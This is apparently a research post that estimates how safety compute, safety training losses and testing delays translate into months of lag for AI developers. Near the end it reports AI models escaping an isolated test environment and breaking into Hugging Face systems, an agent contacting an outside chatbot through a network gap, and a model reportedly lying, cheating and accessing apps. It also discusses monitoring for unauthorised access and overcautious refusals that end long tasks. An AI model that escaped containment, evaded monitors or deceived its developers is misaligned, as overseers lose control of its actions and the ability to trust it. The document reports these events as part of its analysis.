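Final training runs take up a small share of R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, they estimated 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the money spent, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than large training runs do.

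This matters because people often think of an alignment tax as extra compute for the training run. Suppose a new alignment method requires 25% more compute for the final run. If the company can't find any more compute for that run, the method causes a delay of 1.7 months at G = 5. But if final runs use a tenth of R&D compute, the extra amount is only 2.5% of the R&D total. A company that can move chips freely between uses could cover it by trimming all its R&D a little, with a delay of less than six days.

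A company could instead give a fifth of its R&D compute to safety by taking all of it from experiments and leaving the final run at full size. Its next model would come out on time, but later models would be weaker because the company would have tested fewer ideas for improving them. The formula's figure of 1.7 months for a 20% share of R&D depends on treating the whole R&D budget as one pool and assuming that a 20% cut to it does the same harm as a 20% cut to the training run.

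Developers have recently begun to publish figures that can be used in this calculation. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That share corresponds to a lag of two weeks at G = 5 and six days at G = 50.

The 6% figure comes from one week, a small sample, and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Under Dean and Larsen's rules, safety work that also improves capabilities counts as capability work, so the real tax is lower if some of the 6% is work of that kind. Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also says it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated to slow down.

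*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI uses to monitor its models for signs of misbehaviour, such as unauthorised access or data theft, while they train, undergo evaluation or use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, with large differences between kinds of work. The resulting lag depends on how much of the company's R&D compute goes to monitored work. At G = 5, the lag would be 1.4 months if all of it did, about three weeks if half did (a 10% overhead on R&D), and four or five days if a tenth did.

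### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known percentage in this field has an even less certain base. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

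The words "to date" limit this promise to compute OpenAI had in July 2023, although many people took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's compute overall. The sentence also doesn't specify how quickly OpenAI would provide the compute. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Jeremy Kahn (2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the last.

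The choice matters because OpenAI's compute grew so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Taking the end of 2023 as a stand-in for July, and assuming that all uses of compute shrink in proportion, the pledge comes to very different taxes:

| Reading of the pledge | Share of all compute, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Lag at end of 2025, G = 5 |
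|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.7 months |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 2.7 days |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 16 hours |

Even under the middle reading, which sounds generous, the promise would have delayed OpenAI by less than three days by the end of 2025. Using most of the promised compute in the fourth year, which began in July 2026, would have made the delay even shorter. The company's total compute was growing so fast that 20% of the 2023 amount was only about 1% of the total two years later.

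The starting amount is uncertain too. OpenAI probably had less compute running in July 2023 than at the end of the year, but "secured" may also cover chips it had ordered but not yet received.

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never came close to providing the 20% and repeatedly refused requests for more chips. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team had received around 1–2% of the compute, on the oldest hardware. At G = 5, a 1–2% share of compute amounts to a delay of two to five days. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company and was upholding it.

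A useful pledge would specify the pool of compute, the date or period for measuring it, and what counts as safety work. "20% of all R&D compute in each quarter" can be entered directly into the formula.

### Assumptions behind the formula

The conversion assumes that the share stays constant. If a company raises its safety share from 20% to 30%, its lag at G = 5 grows from 1.7 to 2.7 months. If it lowers the share, it catches up, as OpenAI would have done under the second and third readings of its pledge. The conversion also assumes that the tax applies throughout a training run. A 20% tax that begins halfway through a run takes only about 10% of that run's compute and delays it by about three and a half weeks.

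The formula also treats growth as smooth, but companies get compute in lumps, when a data centre opens or a contract begins. A taxed company that falls just short of what it needs might wait anywhere from a day to half a year for the next batch of chips. Growth also varies from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about 3.7x in 2024 and 4.5x in 2025, an average of 4.1x. At that rate, a 20% share delays a company by 1.9 months instead of 1.7. The lags in the table are best read as averages over many such cases, and those measured in days mean only that the delay is small.

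The least secure assumption, which the G = 15 and G = 50 cases depend on, is that the taxed company gets new algorithms as quickly as it would have without the tax. This is reasonable if the improvements come from published research or from staff who move between companies, or if the safety compute is taken from serving customers. It is harder to defend if the compute is taken from experiments, which use most of the R&D budget. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model of Greenblatt's in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. On that model, a 20% cut in R&D compute slows software progress by about 10%, and the delay grows for as long as the cut lasts.

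## Converting a loss of performance into months

The compute formula covers taxes that take chips away from capability work. A tax can instead lower the finished model's performance, as when a company trains at full scale and then finds that the safe version answers fewer questions correctly. The delay in months then depends on how long developers normally take to gain that much performance.

### Why "10% worse" has no fixed value

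If a model scored 90% on a benchmark before safety training, "10% worse" could mean 80% (ten percentage points lower), 81% (a tenth lower) or 89% (a tenth more mistakes). Exact scores remove the ambiguity, but ten percentage points still represent more progress at some places on the scale than at others.

Scores on most benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They stay near zero while the questions are too hard, climb steeply, then flatten once models get almost everything right. In Epoch AI's data on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems modelled on an American school mathematics contest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 38% and o3-mini scored 77%, although the two models are only 4 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini are 6 points apart on the index, yet both scored 87% at the settings Epoch AI compared. If safety training had turned GPT-5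 into GPT-5 mini, OpenAI would have lost about five months of progress, but this test would have shown no loss.

### Using a capability index

The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, so it can keep rising after any one of them saturates. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score in the field has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI finds that a straight line fits the rise well. One point is therefore worth 365/14, or about 26 days:

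lag in months = 12 × ECI points lost / 14

Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. At that rate a point was worth two months.

A developer that runs many benchmarks before and after safety training can compare the two ECI scores directly. With a single benchmark, it first has to undo the S-curve. The index rests on an equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks:

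score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores climb. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The equation is easier to use with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 80% means odds of 4. Each point of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor, so:

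ECI points lost = ln(odds before / odds after) / α

Epoch AI's scores for OTIS Mock AIME imply an α of roughly 0.25 per ECI point. With that value, a drop of ten percentage points costs anything from six weeks to six months:

| Score before | Score after | ECI points lost | Lag at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 4.8 | 4.1 months |
| 50% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.4 months |
| 90% | 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 months |
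| 98% | 88% | 7.6 | 6.5 months |

The first and last rows are not very reliable, because a few badly written questions can decide the result near the top of the scale, and a few lucky guesses can decide it near the bottom. The conversion works best on a benchmark where the model answers between about 20% and 80% of the questions correctly.

Even the full index is too imprecise to detect a small tax. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in Epoch AI's data, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, so the uncertainty is about two and a half months in each direction. Running identical tests on the same model before and after safety training removes some of this noise, but comparing two different models, one safer than the other, does not.

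The rate of 14 points a year may also be out of date for some companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's scores on a related index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the broader speed-up in capabilities as roughly 1.3x to 3x. If a company's pace doubled from 14 points a year, each lost point would set it back 13 days instead of 26. But the field as a whole had not visibly left the old trend by mid-August 2026. The highest score in Epoch AI's data up to then was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the trend line was at 164.5. So 26 days remains a reasonable figure for the frontier.

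### Using time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long skilled people take. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks mostly from software and AI research, then tested which of the tasks AI models could finish.

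Horizons have grown exponentially, so a percentage cut has the same value in months anywhere on the trend. A model whose horizon falls from two hours to one has lost one doubling, and so has a model whose horizon falls from twenty hours to ten. The lag is the number of doublings lost multiplied by the time each one takes:

lag in months = doubling time × ln(horizon before / horizon after) / ln 2

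METR originally estimated the doubling time at about seven months. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months.

| Cut in time horizon | Lag at a 3.6-month doubling | Lag at a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 25% | 1.5 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 3.6 months | 7.0 months |
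| 75% | 7.2 months | 14 months |

This scale roughly agrees with the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At the current trend, the ECI rises 5 points in 4.3 months, a little longer than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The agreement is partly expected, because both trends are based on the same models and both measures include software tasks.

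The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is worth more than four months of progress. The error cancels out if it affects a model equally before and after safety training, but it matters when one developer measures its own model and takes a rival's horizon from somebody else's test. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

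A more serious objection to using horizons is that they may grow more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the research work their models complete. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the conversion, since a model that loses half its horizon still loses one doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, doublings on real work take longer than 3.6 months, and the same cut in horizon sets a model back by more months. The seven-month column is a sensible hedge for anyone who suspects that benchmark tasks are tidier than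 real work.

### Using the compute that would restore the loss

The remaining method is to estimate how much extra compute would restore the lost performance, then apply the compute formula. The extra compute can go into training the model or running it, and the resulting number of months means something different in each case.

For training, Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average across families, converted to the ECI's scale, implies that gaining one point takes about 28% more training compute. Under the compute formula, that increase corresponds to 1.9 months at G = 5, 1.1 months at G = 15 and 0.8 months at G = 50.

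The ECI trend gave 26 days, or 0.86 months, for the same point. The two methods agree only if G is about 33, because a year contains about fourteen 26-day periods, and fourteen successive increases of 28% multiply effective compute by 33. That G lies between the middle and fast growth cases and implies software progress of 6–7x a year. Ho and colleagues obtained their 6x estimate from the same scores, so this result isn't independent evidence for that rate. The estimate of G is also imprecise, ranging from about 20 for the Llama family with the strongest response to compute to about 130 for the one with the weakest.

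This matters when someone adds a performance loss to a compute tax. Suppose a company gives 20% of its compute to safety and its model also loses one ECI point. At G = 5, the total lag is 3.6 months, with 1.7 from the compute and 1.9 from the lost point. At G = 33, the total is 1.6 months. Adding 1.7 months for the compute to 26 days for the lost point would mean assuming no software progress for the first figure and rapid progress for the second. If the company spends extra compute to recover the lost point, it should count only one of the two, the extra compute or the point.

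Leike's inference overhead, from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, measures the tax on running the model. If a fraction f of tasks needs n answers instead of one, the overhead is f × (n − 1). In Leike's example, a tenth of the tasks need four answers, which gives the corrected figure of 30%.

This method can restore only abilities the model still shows some of the time. If the model solves a problem on one attempt in three, four attempts will probably include a correct answer, but the company still needs a reliable way to tell which one it is. If safety training has removed the ability completely, more attempts won't help.

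*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses old price lists from the Internet Archive to work out what it cost at different dates to run AI models on a benchmark and reach a given score. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by about 5x to 10x a year among the models that offered the best value. At 5x a year, falling prices offset a 30% overhead in 12 × ln 1.3 / ln 5, or 2.0 months, and at 10x a year they offset it in 1.4 months.

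The slower rate is probably the better guide to a company's own costs. Prices fell partly because competition reduced profit margins, which doesn't make a model cheaper to run. Models with downloadable weights have thinner margins, because anyone with the hardware can offer them, and their prices fell by 4.6x to 4.7x a year. At that rate, a 30% overhead again takes about two months to disappear. The rate also varies a lot with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31x a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7x. A 30% overhead disappears in one month at the faster of these rates and six months at the slower.

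These are lags in cost, not capability. The company can match the unaligned model's performance on the day it finishes training if it pays 30% more per task. It has to wait two months to get that performance at the price the unaligned model would have had. The lag may not matter in a race to be the first to reach some capability. In a market, the disadvantage is greater than two months suggests, because rivals' prices fall too and the aligned model remains 30% more expensive to run.

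The overhead does become a capability lag if the company uses the model mainly for its own AI research and has no spare chips. The model then completes fewer research tasks with the same compute, as it would under the monitoring overhead that OpenAI reported.

### Measured losses from safety training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects reasoning models. They took three models with 32 billion parameters each, all built on the same Qwen model from Alibaba, and trained them on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. The training took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, but it noticeably reduced the models' performance.

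| Model s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |

With SafeChain, the model lost 10 percentage points on AIME and only 4.2 on MATH500, but its odds of a correct answer fell by 36% on both. The MATH500 loss looks smaller in percentage points because the model's score there was already close to the maximum.

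OTIS Mock AIME imitates the contest that AIME 2024 comes from, so the slope of 0.25 gives a rough conversion. The drop from 40% to 30% is 1.8 ECI points, or 1.5 months. The drop from 40% to 13.3% is 5.9 points, or five months. AIME has only 30 questions, of which the SafeChain model solved nine and the original solved twelve. That difference could be luck, but the scores on the other two tests also fell.

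A second way to convert the loss into months is to compare it with the gain from reasoning training. Alibaba released the underlying Qwen model in September 2024, and s1.1 appeared about five months later. Reasoning training raised the model's GPQA score from 40.4% to 58.6%. SafeChain removed 39% of that gain, equivalent to about two months. DirectRefusal removed more than the entire gain, leaving the model worse at science questions than it was before reasoning training.

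The results for the other two models make it hard to quote a standard tax. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek's model lost one percentage point on GPQA, which is two questions out of 198 and too small to distinguish from no change, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA after training on the same data and became no safer, with its rate of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

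Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so the examples resembled its own reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) builds on a similar idea by prompting a model to generate its own safety examples instead of copying a larger model's. On a small Qwen model, this gave better safety than a common form of reinforcement learning, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other approaches, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects safety examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for responses that a program can check. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the same model before safety training, with no tax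 if performance stays level or rises. The same model before safety training is the right baseline for converting the tax into months, because comparing a safe model with somebody else's unsafe one would also measure every other difference between them.

There are good reasons not to apply these losses to the leading companies. Two of the three models had learned to reason from small sets of worked examples, so another thousand examples of a very different kind could easily overwrite what they had learned. Huang and colleagues also did all the safety training at the end, with no examples meant to preserve reasoning. A large developer can mix the two kinds of training, as OpenAI did when it recovered most of InstructGPT's lost scores. DeepSeek designed the last stage of R1's training to improve harmlessness and reasoning together. The losses could also understate the tax on a frontier model,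 which has to resist determined attackers and behave well over long tasks, a much harder goal than refusing a thousand plainly harmful questions.

### Losses that the scales miss

A single index can't represent every skill equally. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. If the index undervalues a model by the same amount before and after safety training, the error cancels. But if safety training damages the skill that the index undervalues, the measured loss and the lag calculated from it will both be too small.

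A loss in one domain causes a similar problem. Suppose a company removes dangerous biology from its training data, and the model gets worse only at biology. Its ECI might fall by a fraction of a point, equivalent to a few days of progress, even if its biology skills are now a year behind. Which figure matters depends on what the company is racing to achieve. A company that wants to automate AI research should measure programming and research tasks, and could ignore the loss in biology. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the ECI, which help measure losses in those fields.

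The rate of progress also differs between domains. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. In a domain where AI still improves at the old rate of 6 ECI points a year, each lost point equals two months of progress instead of 26 days.

Refusals are even harder to convert into months. A model that refuses legitimate requests is less useful, but few benchmark questions look dangerous enough to trigger a refusal. Leike mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those rivals became more popular, though the products also differed in other ways. Benchmarks can also miss the benefits of alignment. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times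 larger, because InstructGPT had been trained to help them. Measured by people's preferences, the alignment tax was strongly negative.

An occasional unnecessary refusal is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it can end the job when a model is working alone on a long task. If each step has a 0.5% chance of such a refusal, a 100-step task has a 39% chance of at least one. A time-horizon test would detect this if its tasks resembled the real work, and the cut in horizon would convert to months in the usual way. But waiting for more compute wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, since a more capable model with the same refusal policy may stop just as often. The developer would have to change the policy, which could take an afternoon, or might never be worth doing if there was a good reason for the refusals.

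## Counting safety testing and delayed releases

Unlike compute and performance losses, the length of a safety test is already measured in months, so no growth rate is needed to convert it. But it is hard to decide how much of a three-month test puts the developer behind.

Some of the time spent on safety testing may not add to the lag, which includes only time when safety work is the sole reason a model hasn't been released. If a company begins a three-month test two months before training ends, using an unfinished version of the model, the test delays the release by only one month. If the company would have needed that month anyway to find enough chips to serve its customers, the test causes no delay.

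### Delay in series and in parallel

A delay is in series if the company can't start its next training run until the delay ends. It is in parallel if it postpones only the release, while researchers keep working on the next model.

Suppose a company trains one model after another, spends six months on each and releases each as soon as it is ready. It then adds a three-month safety test after every training run. The table shows the month in which the company finishes and releases each model.

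| Model | No test: finished and released | Parallel test: finished | Parallel test: released | Series test: finished | Series test: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Second | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Third | 18 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 |

If a company tests each model for three months while developing the next one, customers get every model three months late, but the company itself has each one on time. The delays add up if the company waits for each test to finish before starting the next model, so it finishes its third model six months late and releases it nine months late.

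These dates assume that the models stay the same, but the company keeps getting more chips during the tests. With tests in series, its third run begins in month 18, when a company without tests would be starting its fourth. Both would have the same number of chips by then, so the company that tests can skip a model size instead of falling further behind with every model.

Software progress is harder to recover, because somebody has to do the research. Suppose all research stops during a three-month delay. At G = 15, software contributes about 41% of the growth (ln 3 / ln 15), so about 1.2 months of the lag remain even after the company has trained a model on its new chips. At G = 50, about 1.8 months remain. At G = 5, where all growth comes from compute, the whole lag disappears. But until that model is ready, the company is three months behind in all three cases, and a rival may overtake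 it.

### Released models and internal models

A parallel delay makes a company's released models late but not its internal ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages: research, when OpenAI trains and tests a model in an isolated environment; internal deployment, when employees use it for real work; and external deployment, when customers get it. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. During internal deployment, it can already reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

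A company loses customers and revenue when it releases a model late. But if it is racing to automate AI research, the date that matters is when its own staff can use the model.

A delay to internal deployment can be partly in series and partly in parallel. OpenAI tests how well a model behaves, and how easily people can monitor it, before employees may use it outside the isolated environment. The next training run can start during these tests. But if researchers would have used the new model to write code and run experiments, their work goes more slowly until they get it. A company that relies heavily on its latest model for research should therefore count part of this delay as in series.

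The kind of delay can also depend on how dangerous the model is. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI does not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, which is a parallel delay. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model, and this requirement can stop training.

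OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Each run would then have to wait for its documentation, but this may add little delay if staff can prepare the documents while other work continues.

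Governments can cause parallel delays too. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Such a request makes customers wait but doesn't stop OpenAI from training its next model.

### Converting months back into compute

A company that stops for D months forgoes the growth it would have had in that time, a factor of G^(D/12). The compute share that would put it equally far behind is:

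equivalent share = 1 − 1/G^(D/12)

If effective compute grows fivefold a year (G = 5), it grows by a factor of 5^(3/12), or about 1.50, in three months. A company three months behind therefore has 1/1.50, or 67%, of the effective compute it would otherwise have had, the same as if it had used 33% of it for safety work.

| Delay in series | Equivalent share at G = 5 | At G = 15 | At G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
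| Two weeks | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| One month | 13% | 20% | 28% |
| Three months | 33% | 49% | 62% |
| Six months | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| Nine months | 70% | 87% | 95% |

Short delays can set a company back as much as large cuts in compute. At G = 5, waiting two weeks puts a company as far behind as Anthropic's estimated 6% safety share would. Waiting three months is equivalent to giving up a third of all compute, far more than even the most generous reading of OpenAI's 20% pledge.

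A company that permanently gives a third of its compute to safety and one that pauses once for three months are both three months behind when the pause ends. The first company stays three months behind, but the second can recover part of the lag as its new chips come into use.

Faster growth shortens the lag caused by spending a share of compute on alignment, but a three-month test run in series adds three months at any growth rate. The share of compute that would cause the same three-month lag therefore rises from 33% at G = 5 to 62% at G = 50.

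A company that expects fast growth should therefore be more willing to use compute to save time. Suppose it could shorten a three-month test in series to two months by giving 10% of its compute to automated testing. At G = 5, diverting that compute sets the company back 0.79 months, so it saves about six days overall. At G = 50, the setback is 0.32 months and the company saves about three weeks. Not every test can be shortened this way, because outside experts may need weeks to discover what a model can do, however many chips they have.

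When a company stops training and uses the freed chips for safety work, counting the weeks of the pause as lag and then adding the compute that safety work used during those weeks counts the same delay twice. OpenAI made a similar change in August 2026, when it paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

### Testing times from GPT-3 to 2025

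OpenAI spent most of the nine months it took to align GPT-3, and most of the three months it needed later, on steps that had to be done in order. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists them: staff collected prompts and examples of good answers, trained the model on those, collected people's comparisons of its answers, trained another model to predict those preferences, used that second model for reinforcement learning, and had people evaluate the result. Each step usually needed some debugging and repetition. More chips would not have sped up this work much.

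If the entire nine months had delayed OpenAI's next training run, they would have been equivalent to a 70% compute share at G = 5. The later three months would have been equivalent to 33%. But little in the process required OpenAI to stop training other models, so most of the delay probably ran in parallel with that training.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card, and the company released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Safety work took up much of that time, but OpenAI was also improving the model and preparing a product, so seven months is an upper limit on how long safety work delayed the release. The end date also depends on what counts as a release, since Microsoft had put GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot in February.

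By 2025 the testing period had apparently become much shorter. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, when it had previously allowed several months. The same month, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) described accusations that the company was lowering its standards to release models faster. OpenAI had just announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but said it would first confirm that the risks had changed.

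Shortening a parallel safety test from months to days brings the release forward by nearly as much time, but barely speeds up the company's internal progress. It therefore makes more sense as a way to win customers than to win a race to more capable AI.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also put on hold its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

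On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under OpenAI's own framework, the safety work could now delay training as well as release. The company still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later.

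A second stop soon followed when, on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring caught an agent in training sending questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network controls. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, 日本時事新聞 reported.

During this stop, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). The next day, in *Managing frontier AI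 risk*, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

The lag in released models was between 17 and 47 days, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray gives only the month of the planned launch. A date in the middle of October gives a lag of about one month.

This estimate assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra was about as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra would have been. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement on GPT-6, especially at working without human help. If GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-6.1 would have been, and OpenAI would have released it in mid-November anyway, customers were behind for about a month and then caught up completely. If the extra safety training made GPT-6.2 weaker than GPT-6.1, the lag was longer than a month.

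The early reception of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't settle the matter, partly because outsiders can't compare it with a model that OpenAI never released. It came second on an index of model intelligence from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) also quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who called it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 to show no obvious progress.

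The lag in internal models is even less certain. The two stops lasted 14 and 11 days, about 0.8 months in total. If all frontier work had halted both times, that would equal a compute share of about 10% at G = 5 and 24% at G = 50. But the first stop covered only reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI meant to deploy, so the real lag was probably shorter.

But these 25 days leave out other delays. On 18 August, a significant number of the training and evaluation jobs for Astra were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The company's largest planned run was also on hold. OpenAI had not said when it would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. If the hold had continued until the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have lasted three months, though OpenAI was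 learning from smaller runs during that time. An internal lag of about a month is a reasonable guess, but anything from one or two weeks to three months would fit what OpenAI has disclosed.

Narrowing that range would require knowing which runs waited, what the researchers did instead, and when OpenAI would have started each run without the safety work. Even OpenAI's staff can only estimate those start dates. The September stop may also have contributed to the late release, in which case adding the internal lag to the release lag would count those 11 days twice.

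How much of its lead a company loses also depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI proposed shared safety standards for AI developers in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post published on 30 November under the names of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. In the post, OpenAI describes its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If every leading company had to stop for the same safety checks, each would reach new capabilities later, but none would lose its lead because of them.

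### Why a two-week slip can cost nothing or first place

Companies improve their internal models more or less continuously, but customers see progress in jumps. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, as 钛媒体's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* pointed out. Suppose a company aims to release a new model every 75 days and safety testing makes each release two weeks late. For 14 of every 75 days, customers have a model that is one release, or 75 days, behind the one they would have had without the tests, and for the other 61 days they have the same model either way. The lag averages 14 days, but on any single date it is either zero or 75 days.

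The effect of a delay looks even more erratic when measured by rank. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, 极客公园 listed the leading scores on Artificial Analysis's index as 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. If OpenAI had released the same model shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it would have taken first place. OpenAI would then have lost the top position if a two-week delay had pushed its release past Anthropic's, at least until its next model. But GPT-6.2 Astra would still have come second if its actual release had been two weeks later, provided no rival launched a better model in between.

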